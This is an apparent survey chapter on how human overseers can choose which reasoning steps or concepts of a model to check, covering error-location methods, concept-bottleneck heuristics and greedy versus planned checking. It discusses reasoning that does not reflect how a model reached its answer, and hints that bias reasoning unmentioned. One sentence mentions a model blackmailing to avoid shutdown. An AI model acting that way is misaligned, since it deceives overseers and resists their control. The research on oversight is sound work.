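Influence does not depend on whether a step is true, so finding mistakes needs other methods. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, start from the assumption that every correct step makes the right answer easier to predict. They train a second model to predict the right answer *Y* from the reasoning so far. If *X<sub>j</sub>* is the reasoning up to and including step *j*, the *information gain* of that step is

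log p(*Y* | *X<sub>j</sub>*) − log p(*Y* | *X<sub>j−1</sub>*).

If a step raises the predicted probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.4, its gain is 1 bit. If the probability stays the same or falls, the step is suspect. Ton and colleagues also prove, under their assumptions, that once a solution reaches a necessary operation that the model could not have learned from its training data, no later step adds information about the right answer, on average over many problems. The average gain should therefore drop to zero at that step and stay there.

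The assumption is strong, because a true step that only repeats or double-checks an earlier one also adds no information and would look like an error. The method also requires the right answer, which an overseer usually lacks. It better suits a developer who has a set of solved problems and wants to know which operations a model does badly.

Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, found a way to drop that requirement after training. They give each step a hidden value, 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and look for the list of values *v* that best fits the right answer *y*\*. For a question *x* and reasoning *z*, the score of a list is the probability that the language model assigns to the list and the right answer together:

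*R*(*v*) = P(*v*, *y*\* | *x*, *z*).

Forty steps allow about a trillion lists of values, too many to score one by one. The search builds a first guess step by step, then flips one randomly chosen value at a time. It always keeps a flip that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. Kim and colleagues then train a model on the results to label steps without being given the answer.

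In tests on reasoning with planted errors, the search labelled 91% to 96% of steps correctly on artificial logic puzzles, depending on the language model. The best prompting method, which was also given the right answer, never exceeded 70%. On grade-school mathematics, the search labelled only 61% to 75% of steps correctly. Flagging a false statement in a logic puzzle also corrects it, but someone has to redo a wrong sum before judging the steps that use it.

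The trained labeller also helped repair answers. On logic puzzles with planted errors, Kim and colleagues negated every statement that it flagged and had the model answer again. The larger of two models then solved 81% to 87% of the puzzles, up from 52% to 65%. When the models looked for the errors themselves, accuracy fell in four of the six comparisons. Most of the evidence comes from planted errors, and natural ones may be harder to find.

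Newer models are better at locating errors without special training. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports results on five tasks in which a model must name the first wrong step. GPT-4 scored between 17% and 62%, and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 scored between 64% and 92%. Current models probably score higher.

### Replacing the first wrong step

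Locating an error does not guarantee a repair. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that four small open-weight models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when they had the error's location.

*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), short for "intervention training", provides the clearest measurement of what a repair achieves. Yang and colleagues took 334 olympiad-level problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. The same model compared one of its failed attempts with a reference solution, listed the wrong steps, wrote a replacement for the first one and continued from the replacement. Yang and colleagues chose the first error because later ones often follow from it. They counted how many problems the model solved at least once, and what share of all continuations were right.

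| The model continues from | Problems solved at least once | Continuations that were right |
|---|---|---|
| The original wrong step | 29 of 334 | 0.0713% |
| The point just before it | 31 of 334 | 0.0726% |
| A replacement written without the reference solution | 47 of 334 | 0.171% |
| A replacement written with the reference solution | 80 of 334 | 1.56% |

The replacement made a correct answer about 22 times as likely, although more than 98% of continuations still failed. Most of the benefit depended on the reference solution. An overseer who understands the problem might supply the same knowledge, but Yang and colleagues did not test this with people. The two measures in the table are also slightly inconsistent. With the stated 32 continuations per problem, solving 29 problems would require a success rate of at least 0.27%, so the percentages probably come from a larger set of runs.

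The first two rows show that correcting a step can help a lot even when the step has little measured influence. Resampling from just before the wrong step was hardly better than keeping it, because the model would have gone wrong anyway, so by the resampling measure the step had almost no influence on success. Yet replacing it with a step the model would rarely write by itself more than doubled the number of problems the model solved. Resampling explores only what the model tends to do, so an overseer who used it to choose steps to correct would have passed over these steps.

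### How models recover from altered steps

A false step does the most harm if the model goes on to rely on it. To find out how often this happens, von Recum and colleagues took mathematics, science and logic problems that nine reasoning models had all solved, and altered each model's reasoning. The changes included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a passage from Wikipedia and a paraphrase of everything written so far. Each model then continued from its own altered reasoning eight times.

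The models nearly always recovered, meaning that most of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Early changes did more harm than later ones, and the smallest model recovered least well. Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait". The paraphrase added no error but did the most consistent damage, apparently because it removed the hesitant phrases and the models continued in the same confident style.

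Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, got less reassuring results from a 9-billion-parameter model with no special training in reasoning. They altered one step of a correct solution, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model ended with a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning tasks. When they changed a number in hard multi-step arithmetic, the figure was 64.5%. A model trained for reasoning went wrong in only 16.8% of cases on the hard tasks. The automatic labels probably overstate the problem. In a random sample from the hard tasks, two human annotators attributed 24% of cases to the altered step, while the automatic labels attributed 44%, but the annotators found the same order of difficulty.

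On easy problems, a false step often leaves the answer unchanged, so checking it does little for an overseer who only cares about the answer. On problems near the limit of the model's ability, errors are more likely to carry through, especially early ones. In Jia and Mu's data, 33.5% of errors planted a quarter of the way through led to a wrong answer, compared with 22.5% of those planted three quarters of the way through. Natural errors need not come early, so these figures alone don't justify concentrating checks on the early steps of hard problems. In the failed attempts that Yang and colleagues studied, more than 60% of first errors came after the 50th step.

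### Whether the written steps carry the answer

A more basic objection is that the model may not have used its written steps to reach the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) tracked the probability of the final answer through the reasoning of several families of models. The probability often settled in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. But the step where the probability jumps may not have caused the jump. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) notes that the text before that step may already be enough for the model to work out the same answer.

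The written steps can matter even less when the prompt suggests an answer. Du and colleagues asked a small reasoning model to judge who was in the wrong in everyday disputes. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that clearly changed how likely the model was to reach its final verdict, compared with only 15% when the prompt suggested a verdict.

How much this matters depends on what the overseer wants from a check. If the written steps form a complete argument and all of them are true, the answer is right however the model found it. A mathematician who guesses a theorem and proves it afterwards has still proved it. An engineer deciding whether to accept the load calculation therefore needs to know which steps the argument logically depends on. A step the model wrote after settling on its answer can be as worth checking as an earlier one. If she finds it false, that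 argument no longer supports the answer, although the answer may still be right.

The objection is stronger when the overseer plans to correct a step and have the model continue, because correcting a step the model does not use will not change its answer. It is also stronger when she wants to know why the model acted as it did. For example, confirming that a company plans to shut a model down does not show that this was the model's reason for blackmail.

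Hidden influences can also bias reasoning without producing a single false step for the overseer to find. For 40 multiple-choice questions, Macar and colleagues selected reasoning in which a hint in the prompt had pushed a model towards a wrong answer but was never mentioned. They copied the first part of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. Across all the reasoning they collected, the word "Wait" was also 30% less common when the model had seen a hint. They conclude that the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to backtrack. An overseer could check every recalled fact, find them all true and still accept a wrong answer, because the facts against it never appear in the reasoning.

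## Simple scoring rules tested on concept models

Measuring the influence of one written reasoning step takes hundreds of runs of a language model. Measuring the influence of one concept in a concept bottleneck model takes two runs of the last stage, *f*, one with the concept set to present and one with it set to absent. Simple rules for choosing checks therefore take less computation to test on concept models, and most such tests use them. Each rule gives every unchecked concept a score, and the overseer checks the concept with the highest score. A fixed rule of this kind, with few or no parameters to fit, is called a *heuristic*.

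### The rules and their formulas

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) sets out five rules that an overseer could use. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the probability the model gives to concept *i*, and let *Y* be its probabilities for the possible answers. *Y*<sub>1</sub> and *Y*<sub>0</sub> are the new answer probabilities after someone sets concept *i* to present or absent, respectively.

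The simplest rule gives each concept a random score, which puts the concepts in random order. Koh and colleagues used it for their bird images, and other rules are useful only if they beat it.

"Most uncertain first" again scores a concept by its entropy, H(*p<sub>i</sub>*). The reasoning is that a confident prediction is probably already right, so checking it would seldom correct anything. The rule does not use *f*.

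The contribution rule scores how much the concept's current value adds to the outputs of *f*:

Σ<sub>j</sub> |*p<sub>i</sub>* × ∂*f<sub>j</sub>*/∂*p<sub>i</sub>*|.

Here *f<sub>j</sub>* is the output for answer *j*, and the derivative is the rate at which that output changes with the concept's value. The idea comes from methods for explaining neural network predictions. It works poorly for choosing what to check when the model wrongly predicts that a concept is absent, because *p<sub>i</sub>* is then near zero and so is the score, however important the concept is.

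The other two rules try out both possible results of the check and weight them by their probabilities. One measures the expected change in the answer,

*p<sub>i</sub>* D<sub>KL</sub>(*Y*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *Y*) + (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*) D<sub>KL</sub>(*Y*<sub>0</sub> ‖ *Y*),

using the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as the resampling studies. The other measures the expected drop in the answer's entropy,

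H(*Y*) − *p<sub>i</sub>* H(*Y*<sub>1</sub>) − (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*) H(*Y*<sub>0</sub>).

Shin and colleagues print this last formula with the opposite sign, which would put the least informative checks first if anyone followed it literally.

Chauhan and colleagues had already proposed a rule called CooP, short for Cooperative Prediction, that also takes account of what a check costs. Its score is

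α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost.

The uncertainty is the entropy of the concept. The influence compares the current probability of the model's favoured answer, *k*, with the average of its probabilities after the two possible results:

|*p<sub>i</sub>* *Y*<sub>1</sub>(*k*) + (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*) *Y*<sub>0</sub>(*k*) − *Y*(*k*)|.

Chauhan and colleagues rescale each of the three parts to run from 0 to 1 and tune the weights α, β and γ on a separate set of labelled cases. Tuning only three weights takes few labels. On bird images, CooP reached its best performance using less than 20% of those cases. The policy recalculates the scores after every check.

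### The rules on one X-ray

Suppose a model decides whether a chest X-ray is abnormal from three findings. It computes

*z* = 0.4 × (support device) + 3 × (enlarged heart) + 4 × (fluid around the lungs) − 1.5

and turns *z* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). It gives the three findings probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.05. That makes *z* equal to 1, so the model puts the chance that the X-ray is abnormal at 0.73.

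| Finding | Model's probability | Chance of "abnormal" if present | Chance of "abnormal" if absent | Uncertainty (bits) | Expected change (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support device | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.006 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.274 |
| Fluid | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.025 |

For the heart, the divergence from the current answer is 0.082 bits if the heart is enlarged and 0.723 bits if it is not, so the expected change is 0.7 × 0.082 + 0.3 × 0.723 = 0.274 bits.

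Under the "most uncertain first" rule, a radiologist would check the support device, but the model would call the X-ray abnormal whatever she found. Under the expected change rule, she would check the heart, the only one of the three findings that can change the answer to "normal". The contribution rule also puts the heart first, with a score of 2.1. It gives fluid only 0.2, although fluid has the largest weight in the model.

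If the model updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the expected change and the expected drop in entropy would both equal the information that the check carries about the answer, but here they differ. The expected drop is 0.206 bits for the heart and −0.012 bits for fluid, as if looking for fluid would leave the radiologist less certain on average. This happens because *f* takes the probability 0.05 as an input, as though fluid were one-twentieth present. If the model instead averaged its predictions with and without fluid, weighted by their probabilities, it would put the chance of an abnormal X-ray at 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.69 = 0.705 rather than 0.731.

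CooP's influence score, as printed, measures only this discrepancy. It is 0.026 for fluid, 0.047 for the heart and 0.002 for the device, and it would be zero for every concept if the model followed Bayes' rule. The formula averages before taking the absolute value, so a rise after one result cancels a fall after the other. Checking the heart moves the probability up or down by 0.24 on average, but its score is only a fifth of that. Averaging the absolute changes would avoid the problem.

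### Results on birds and skin

Shin and colleagues compared their rules on photographs of birds and skin disease, and on artificial data. For each test image, they ranked the concepts by score, replaced the predictions with the dataset's labels in that order, and recorded the error in the final answer after each replacement. No person took part in the checking. They computed the scores once per image, so the results of earlier checks did not change the order.

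In the bird model, again with 112 attributes, a single wrong attribute raised the error rate by about 25 percentage points. Halving the error took 43 corrections in random order and 12 with the most uncertain attributes first. After 20 corrections, the error had fallen by less than 4 points in random order and by more than 16 points under the uncertainty rule.

A person looking at a wing usually reports its colour rather than answering a separate yes-or-no question about each possible colour. Shin and colleagues therefore also corrected whole groups of related attributes, scoring each group by the average of its members. Halving the error then took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 with the most uncertain groups first. The random order needed about the same share as before (39% compared with 38%), but the uncertainty rule needed 25% instead of 11%. Shin and colleagues suspect that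 averaging hides useful differences between the members of a group. Later papers cite the comparison of 12 with 43 attributes, but 7 against 11 groups is probably closer to what the rule would save a person.

The skin dataset has 3,230 images. The model predicted whether a lesion was benign or malignant from 22 concepts that experts had labelled. Expected change did best here among the rules an overseer could use, but its lead over random order was smaller than on the birds. Correcting every concept brought the error to zero on the birds but left it at about 29% on the skin images, probably because the 22 concepts leave out much of what separates benign from malignant lesions.

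No rule was best everywhere. The entropy-drop rule did worse than random order on birds when *f* had learned from predicted concepts instead of true ones. On artificial data, its rank depended on how many answers resembled one another. It did worse than random order when no two answers had similar concepts, but beat every other usable rule when the answers came in families of ten similar ones. The contribution rule lost its advantage over random order when concepts were corrected in groups. "Most uncertain first" was more dependable, but it fell behind other rules on extremely noisy artificial inputs. Shin and colleagues think a concept predictor with very low accuracy is no longer more uncertain where it is wrong.

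For comparison, Shin and colleagues also ranked concepts by the size of the model's actual error, |*p<sub>i</sub>* − *c<sub>i</sub>*|, where *c<sub>i</sub>* is the true value. This ranking did exceptionally well on all three kinds of data. Nobody could use it in practice, because it requires knowing the result of every check in advance, but it shows how much an overseer would gain from better information about where the model is wrong.

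### The computing cost

Expected change and entropy drop need the most computation because they try out both results of every check. With *k* concepts, they require 2*k* + 2 runs of *f*, which is 226 for the birds. The contribution rule requires the equivalent of three runs, and random order and "most uncertain first" require one.

This hardly matters for a small model. Shin and colleagues measured 0.03 milliseconds for a run of *f* and 18.7 milliseconds for a run of *g*, the part that predicts the concepts. The people who originally labelled the birds took about 0.7 seconds per attribute. The 226 runs take about 7 milliseconds, or 1% of the time for one check, and including them did not change the ranking of the rules. Random order would be the best rule only if computation were slow compared with the person's checks. That is unlikely for these classifiers, but more plausible when the last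 stage is a large language model.

The person's time mattered more. The expected change rule tended to start with attributes that take longer to label, so counting checks instead of seconds makes it look somewhat better than it is.

### Problems with the bird labels

Shin and colleagues found two flaws in how the bird data is usually prepared, and both affect how much the main result can be trusted.

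The first concerns attributes that the labellers could not see, which researchers commonly record as absent. If a black tern's wing is hidden, the label for "black wing" becomes "no", and the correction gives the model false information. Shin and colleagues measured the damage on images where the model had predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have had no effect. Instead, the error rose with each correction, to more than seven times its original level.

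The second fault is more serious. Like Koh and colleagues, researchers usually give all birds of a species the same labels, decided by majority vote over the photographs. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, so a black tern with white underparts also gets the label "black". An overseer who correctly reported white could push the model away from the right species. When Shin and colleagues trained and corrected a model with each photograph's own labels, neither random order nor "most uncertain first" reduced the error. Even the order that used the true values helped less than before, and the error began to rise after about 10 corrections.

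Majority labels also carry information about the answer, because the typical wing shape of a species helps to identify it even when the wing is not visible in the photograph. Chauhan and colleagues illustrate CooP with a bird whose wings are closed. A fixed order selects questions about bill shape and wing colour, which the model can infer from the image, while CooP selects questions about wing shape and the colour under the tail, which is in shadow. They present this as an advantage, and with majority labels it is one, but a person with the same photograph cannot see the shape of a closed wing either. The features a model is least sure of are often the hardest for anyone to see, so the experiments may exaggerate the benefit of asking about them.

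Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, report a small test without majority voting. They used 25 bird species, with each photograph's own labels for 312 attributes, and chose corrections by how likely they were to change the predicted species. Accuracy was 39.6% with no corrections, 43.6% with at most one, 42.5% with at most ten and 70.6% with all of them. The small differences mean little because this was a single training run, but the results show no sign of the steep early gains that the bird results are known for. The same method worked better on skin lesions with seven concepts labelled by clinicians, where up to five corrections raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%.

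### CooP, its rivals and an oracle

Chauhan and colleagues tested CooP on the bird dataset, the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues had used, and CheXpert, a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays. On CheXpert, the model had to classify X-rays as normal or abnormal using 13 concepts, whose labels software had extracted from radiologists' reports. As in the study by Shin and colleagues, dataset labels replaced a person's answers. Chauhan and colleagues treated experiments with people as outside the scope of their paper.

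CooP beat a static order on all three datasets, particularly in the first few checks, and the static order beat a random one on all three. The static order started with the concept that most improved performance on a separate set of cases, then added the concept that improved it most in combination with the first, and so on. The size of CooP's gain is less clear. The abstract gives 5–10% after five checks "over competitive baselines", while the results section gives 20–25% over any static order.

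On the bird data, the uncertainty and influence scores each beat the static order when used alone, and the two together did better than either. But adding the scores is a crude way to combine them, because a very uncertain concept with no influence still gets a high total.

To include costs, Chauhan and colleagues asked domain experts how hard each CheXpert concept is to label. Concepts that almost anyone could identify, such as a fracture or a support device, cost 1, moderately difficult ones cost 3, and very difficult ones cost 10. The other two datasets had no natural costs, so the researchers assigned random ones between 1 and 7. On all three datasets, CooP performed better for the same total cost when its score included the cost term. Even without that term, it performed better than the random and static orders.

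They also computed an *oracle greedy policy*, which uses the true answer to pick whichever next check helps most. It did noticeably better than CooP on every dataset. Chauhan and colleagues take the gap as a sign that more sophisticated policies could improve on CooP. No policy could close all of the gap, however, because the oracle effectively uses each check's result when choosing it, while an overseer deciding whether to check the heart does not yet know whether it is enlarged. The oracle is also not a strict upper limit, since it considers only one step at a time.

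The most complex method compared with CooP was a policy from active feature acquisition, trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward. On the bird and knee X-ray datasets, it did badly in the first few checks but then improved quickly, eventually doing slightly better than CooP on the knee X-rays. On CheXpert it did no better than random order, despite having far more training data than on the other datasets. Chauhan and colleagues attribute its poor results to its need for data and to its fixing the trade-off between accuracy and cost during training.

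The comparison between the learned policy and the simple rule was confounded because the two methods started with different information. The reinforcement-learning policy started from general-purpose image features and had to request each concept, while CooP started with the bottleneck model's guess about every concept. Some of the early gap therefore probably comes from this difference and not from how each method chose concepts. Later learned policies, such as the one in IntCEM, a concept model trained together with its own checking policy, use the model's guesses.

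### When a true correction makes the answer worse

The rules that use the answer measure how far a check is likely to move it, not whether it moves towards the truth. Suppose the example X-ray really is abnormal because of fluid that the model has missed, and the heart is a normal size. Under the rule of expected change, the radiologist checks the heart first. She correctly reports that it is not enlarged, and the chance of "abnormal" falls from 0.73 to 0.25, because the model had the right answer for a wrong reason and her correction removed that reason. A second check, for fluid, would raise the chance to 0.94, but if she can make only one check, she ends up with a less accurate answer than if she had made none.

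A single bad case like this does not refute the rule, because Good's theorem says only that checks do no harm on average, and only if the model's probabilities are accurate and it updates them properly. Concept models often fail both conditions. On the skin images, corrections increased the error under every selection rule whenever *f* had not learned from true concepts. Chauhan and colleagues saw accuracy fall after some corrections even under the oracle, which they attribute partly to concepts that were rare in the training data. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that correcting several concepts can increase the error, because the predicted values carry extra information about the image that a correction removes.

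According to *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026), the ideal is to choose the concepts that most improve the final prediction. *TRACE* (2026) aimed for this directly by ranking concepts by how much correcting each one had helped on past cases. It tested the ranking against a random order, using a model that assesses how brain tumours respond to treatment. Correcting concepts in random order reduced the score (macro F1, an average over the four possible assessments that runs from 0 to 1) from 0.481 with no corrections to 0.392 with six. The ranked order kept it at 0.481 throughout. *TRACE* takes the gap as evidence that the ranking is meaningful, but making no corrections would have done just as well. Without that baseline, the ranking would have appeared to improve predictions when it had only avoided making them worse.

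*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) instead scores each concept by how far correcting it would move the prediction towards a target answer chosen in advance, and stops when the prediction matches the target. This helps explain a known mistake by showing which concepts would have had to be different for the model to reach the right answer. But an overseer who does not yet know the right answer has no target to supply. If she used the model's current answer as the target, she would be looking only for reasons to agree with it.

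### What later comparisons use

The results of Shin and Chauhan are now three and four years old, but later papers still usually evaluate with the two simplest rules, correcting concepts in random order or correcting the most uncertain first. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared the two. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) corrected the most uncertain concepts first to test whether its training method produced better uncertainty estimates. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) picked groups of concepts at random.

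Choosing a good rule can matter more than improving the model. In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) added a component that learns which concepts tend to go together, so that correcting one also updates the others. They measured each method by the area under its curve of accuracy against number of corrections, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the plain bird model, correcting the most uncertain concepts first, rather than in random order, raised the area from 0.893 to 0.955. Adding the new component raised it only to 0.968. However, the area covers the whole range up to 112 corrections, and Hoffmann and colleagues expect people to make only a few.

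Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) report results for small numbers of corrections in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*. They studied models whose training labels contain mistakes, using all the rules from Shin and colleagues, including the formula with the reversed sign. The table shows the percentage of birds the model classified correctly after five or ten corrections, again made using the dataset labels.

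| Concept labels flipped in training | No corrections | Five, random | Five, most uncertain first | Ten, random | Ten, most uncertain first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 75.6 | 81.8 | 76.8 | 87.0 |
| 20% | 50.3 | 56.2 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 82.0 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 10.7 |

The uncertainty rule also beat the contribution rule. Its advantage was largest at 20%, where the model made enough mistakes to need correction and its uncertainty still helped identify many of them. At 40%, the model was almost useless even after ten corrections chosen by either rule.

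Skirzyński and colleagues used a rule closer to the value of information. It scores a concept by its *responsiveness*, the probability that checking it will change the predicted answer. In the example X-ray, responsiveness is 0.3 for the heart and 0 for the other two findings, because the chance of "abnormal" falls below one half only if the heart turns out not to be enlarged. They check a case only if some concept or set of concepts within the budget scores above 0.2. They preferred this rule to those from Shin and colleagues because it targets the concepts most likely to change the prediction. It also scores sets, so it can find pairs of concepts that change the answer only together.

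Responsiveness still doesn't measure how much better the new answer would be. If the heart is not enlarged, switching to "normal" raises the chance of being right from 0.25 to 0.75. Another check might have the same 0.3 chance of changing the answer but lower the probability of "abnormal" only to 0.49. It would get the same score, although switching would raise the chance of being right only from 0.49 to 0.51.

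They tested the responsiveness rule on drawings of fictional robots, which a model had to sort into two types using seven concepts. With perfect corrections, checking at most one concept per robot raised accuracy from 84.5% to 91.8%, and correcting all seven on the robots the rule selected raised it only to 92.0%. They did not run the other rules on the same robots. The concept that most often needed correcting was whether a robot had knees, which the model detected no better than chance. A static rule that always asked about the knees might have done nearly as well.

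For tasks in which the model may leave a decision to a person, Skirzyński and colleagues used a different score, adapted from earlier work:

*p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*) × |*h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>0</sub>| / cost.

Here *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>0</sub> are the probabilities of one of the two possible answers when the concept is present and absent, respectively. This rule uses the same three quantities as CooP but multiplies them, so a concept with no influence on the answer scores zero, however uncertain it is. The overseer rechecks the scores after each result and stops once the model is confident enough to answer.

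The test task was to decide whether completed Sudoku grids were valid, with the 27 rows, columns and blocks as concepts. The model had to aim for 99% accuracy on the grids it decided alone. On blurred images, it could decide 58.8% of the grids alone and 70.6% after up to three checks on each of the others. After subtracting the share of concepts that had to be checked, the saving in work rose from 58.8% to 66.6%. Checking every concept on the undecided grids saved no more than that.

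## Choosing checks one at a time or planning ahead

Most of the rules tested on concept models, including CooP, score each check by what it would achieve on its own. But when an overseer can make three checks, one that is useless alone can make a later one valuable. A *greedy* or *myopic* policy ignores this and repeatedly picks the check with the best immediate expected gain, given the results so far. A *planning* policy also accounts for what a check makes possible later, which requires more computation and more knowledge of how the claims depend on one another.

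### Checking as a sequence of decisions

Schütz, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AFABench*, set out active feature acquisition as a decision process. In the overseer's terms, it has these parts:

- The *state* is the set of claims she has checked so far, with the results.
- An *action* is either a check on one of the remaining claims or a decision to stop.
- *Stopping* ends the process, and she then acts on the model's answer.
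- The *reward* is negative. She pays for each check, and when she stops she bears the loss from any mistake in the final decision.

Under a *fixed budget*, the overseer's checks on one case may cost at most *B* in total. Under a *price per check*, she has no limit, but each check adds α times its cost to her loss, so the policy must also specify when to stop checking.

*Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings* (von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues, 2023) lists several of the formulation's assumptions, including that every measurement is free of error and that measuring a feature changes neither the features nor the right answer. A person checking a proof may well make mistakes, which would violate the first assumption.

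Let *L*(*s*) be the expected loss from stopping in state *s*, and let *V*(*s*) be the expected total of losses and payments if she acts as well as possible from *s* onwards. Then

*V*(*s*) = min{ *L*(*s*), min<sub>i</sub> [ α*q<sub>i</sub>* + E[*V*(*s* + *i*)] ] }.

The first term is the cost of stopping now, and the second is the cost of making the best next check and then continuing optimally. Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is the cost of checking claim *i*, *s* + *i* is the state after that check, and E averages over its possible results. Under a fixed budget, α is 0 and the inner minimum covers only the checks that fit within her remaining budget.

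If each of forty claims can be unchecked, found true or found false, there are 3<sup>40</sup> possible states, about 12 billion billion. With three checks, the engineer can reach only 82,241 of them, few enough for a computer to solve the equation exactly. Getting the probabilities is harder, because she would need to know how likely step 23 is to be true if step 5 is true and step 17 is false, and the same for every other combination.

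A greedy policy avoids most of this by assuming that it will stop after the next check. That replaces *V*(*s* + *i*) with *L*(*s* + *i*), so checking claim *i* is better than stopping if

*L*(*s*) − E[*L*(*s* + *i*)] > α*q<sub>i</sub>*.

With the engineer's payoffs, the left side is the value of the check. With the logarithmic penalty described earlier, and accurate probabilities, it is the information that claim *C<sub>i</sub>* is expected to give about the answer *Y*, written I(*Y*; *C<sub>i</sub>* | *s*). Dividing by the cost gives the greedy rule in AFABench, which is to make the check with the highest

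I(*Y*; *C<sub>i</sub>* | *s*) / *q<sub>i</sub>*.

If the policy accounts for the time each check takes, it stops once no check would remove more than α bits of entropy per minute. In the engineer's example, checking A removes 0.385 bits and checking C removes 0.041. If A takes 20 minutes to check and C takes one, the rates are 0.019 and 0.041 bits per minute, so the policy starts with C.

### When greedy choice is provably good

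Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, found a condition under which a greedy policy can never do much worse than the best possible one. Write Δ(*i* | *s*) for the expected benefit of check *i* in state *s*. The condition has two parts:

- Δ(*i* | *s*) is never negative.
- Δ(*i* | *s*) never rises as more results come in. If state *s*′ contains all the results in *s* and some others, then Δ(*i* | *s*) ≥ Δ(*i* | *s*′).

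The second part is *adaptive submodularity*, a form of diminishing returns. If both parts hold, a greedy policy with *k* checks achieves on average at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best adaptive policy achieves with *k* checks. With 2*k* checks, the greedy policy achieves at least 86% of what the best policy achieves with *k*. If the overseer can only roughly estimate what each check is worth, but always picks one worth at least half as much as the best available, she still achieves at least 39% with *k* checks.

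Suppose the engineer only wants to find one mistake, and each step is wrong independently of the others. Until she finds a mistake, checking a step with a 20% chance of being wrong gives her a 20% chance of success. After she finds one, checking that step has no benefit. The benefit of checking a step therefore never rises, so the condition holds. In this case, checking the steps most likely to be wrong first is optimal, not just near-optimal.

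The condition can fail if mistakes come in clusters. If one wrong sign makes others more likely, finding the first raises the expected benefit of the next check for an overseer who wants to find as many mistakes as possible. Golovin and Krause describe the condition informally as an absence of synergies between items. In their extreme counterexample, a treasure hunt, the states of a group of items together reveal where the treasure is. The two doubtful signs from the earlier section, which are worth checking only together, are a small version of this. Golovin and Krause prove that, without the condition, no fast algorithm can guarantee a good result in general, under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

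### Several checks on A, B and C

The engineer's worked example also violates the condition. The answer is right if A holds and at least one of B and C holds. If she checks A and finds it true, the answer is right with probability 0.975, and accepting it is worth 0.875.

| What she does next | Expected value before paying for checks | Gain | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts now | 0.875 | – | 0 |
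| Checks B | 0.875 | 0 | 1 |
| Checks C | 0.95 | 0.075 | 1 |
| Checks C, then B if C is false | 0.975 | 0.10 | 1.05 |
| Checks B, then C if B is false | 0.975 | 0.10 | 1.5 |

B matters only if C fails. In that case the answer has a 0.5 chance of being right, and she would have to reject it unless she checked B. Checking B is then worth 0.5, because half the time it lets her accept a right answer. The value of checking B has risen from 0 to 0.5, which adaptive submodularity rules out.

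A greedy policy can therefore stop too early. If each check costs 0.08, no single check gains enough to justify its cost once A is confirmed, so a greedy engineer accepts the answer. Checking C, and B if necessary, would cost 1.05 × 0.08 = 0.084 on average and gain 0.10, so she misses a net gain of 0.016.

A greedy policy can also start with the wrong claim. Suppose checks are free but she can make only two, and she has not yet made any. A has by far the highest value, 0.40, so a greedy policy checks A and then, if A is true, C. She accepts only if both are true, which is worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 on average. The best plan starts with C. If C is true, she checks A. If C is false, she checks B, and if B is true she accepts without checking A, because the answer is then right with probability 0.9. This plan is worth 0.8675 on average.

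In both cases the engineer loses little by choosing checks greedily. With two checks, the greedy policy still achieves 97% of the possible gain over accepting the answer unchecked, even though the condition for the 63% guarantee does not hold.

### Claims that show where to look

The loss is larger when one claim determines which of the others matter. Suppose a model's answer is that a second bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries. The records do not show which of two grades of steel the builders used, so the model gives a separate calculation for each grade. The grades are equally likely, each calculation has a 0.7 chance of being right, and the answer is right only if the calculation for the actual grade is right. The engineer has the same payoffs as before and can make two checks. She can use each check to test the steel or go through one calculation.

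Testing the steel is worth nothing by itself, because whichever grade the engineer finds, the answer still has a 0.7 chance of being right and she would still reject it. Checking one calculation is worth 0.175, because if it is right, the answer's chance of being right rises to 0.85 and accepting it has an expected value of 0.25. So a greedy engineer checks one calculation and, if it is right, checks the other. She accepts the answer only if both are right, which gives her an expected value of 0.49. If she instead tests the steel first and then checks the calculation that applies, her expected value is 0.70.

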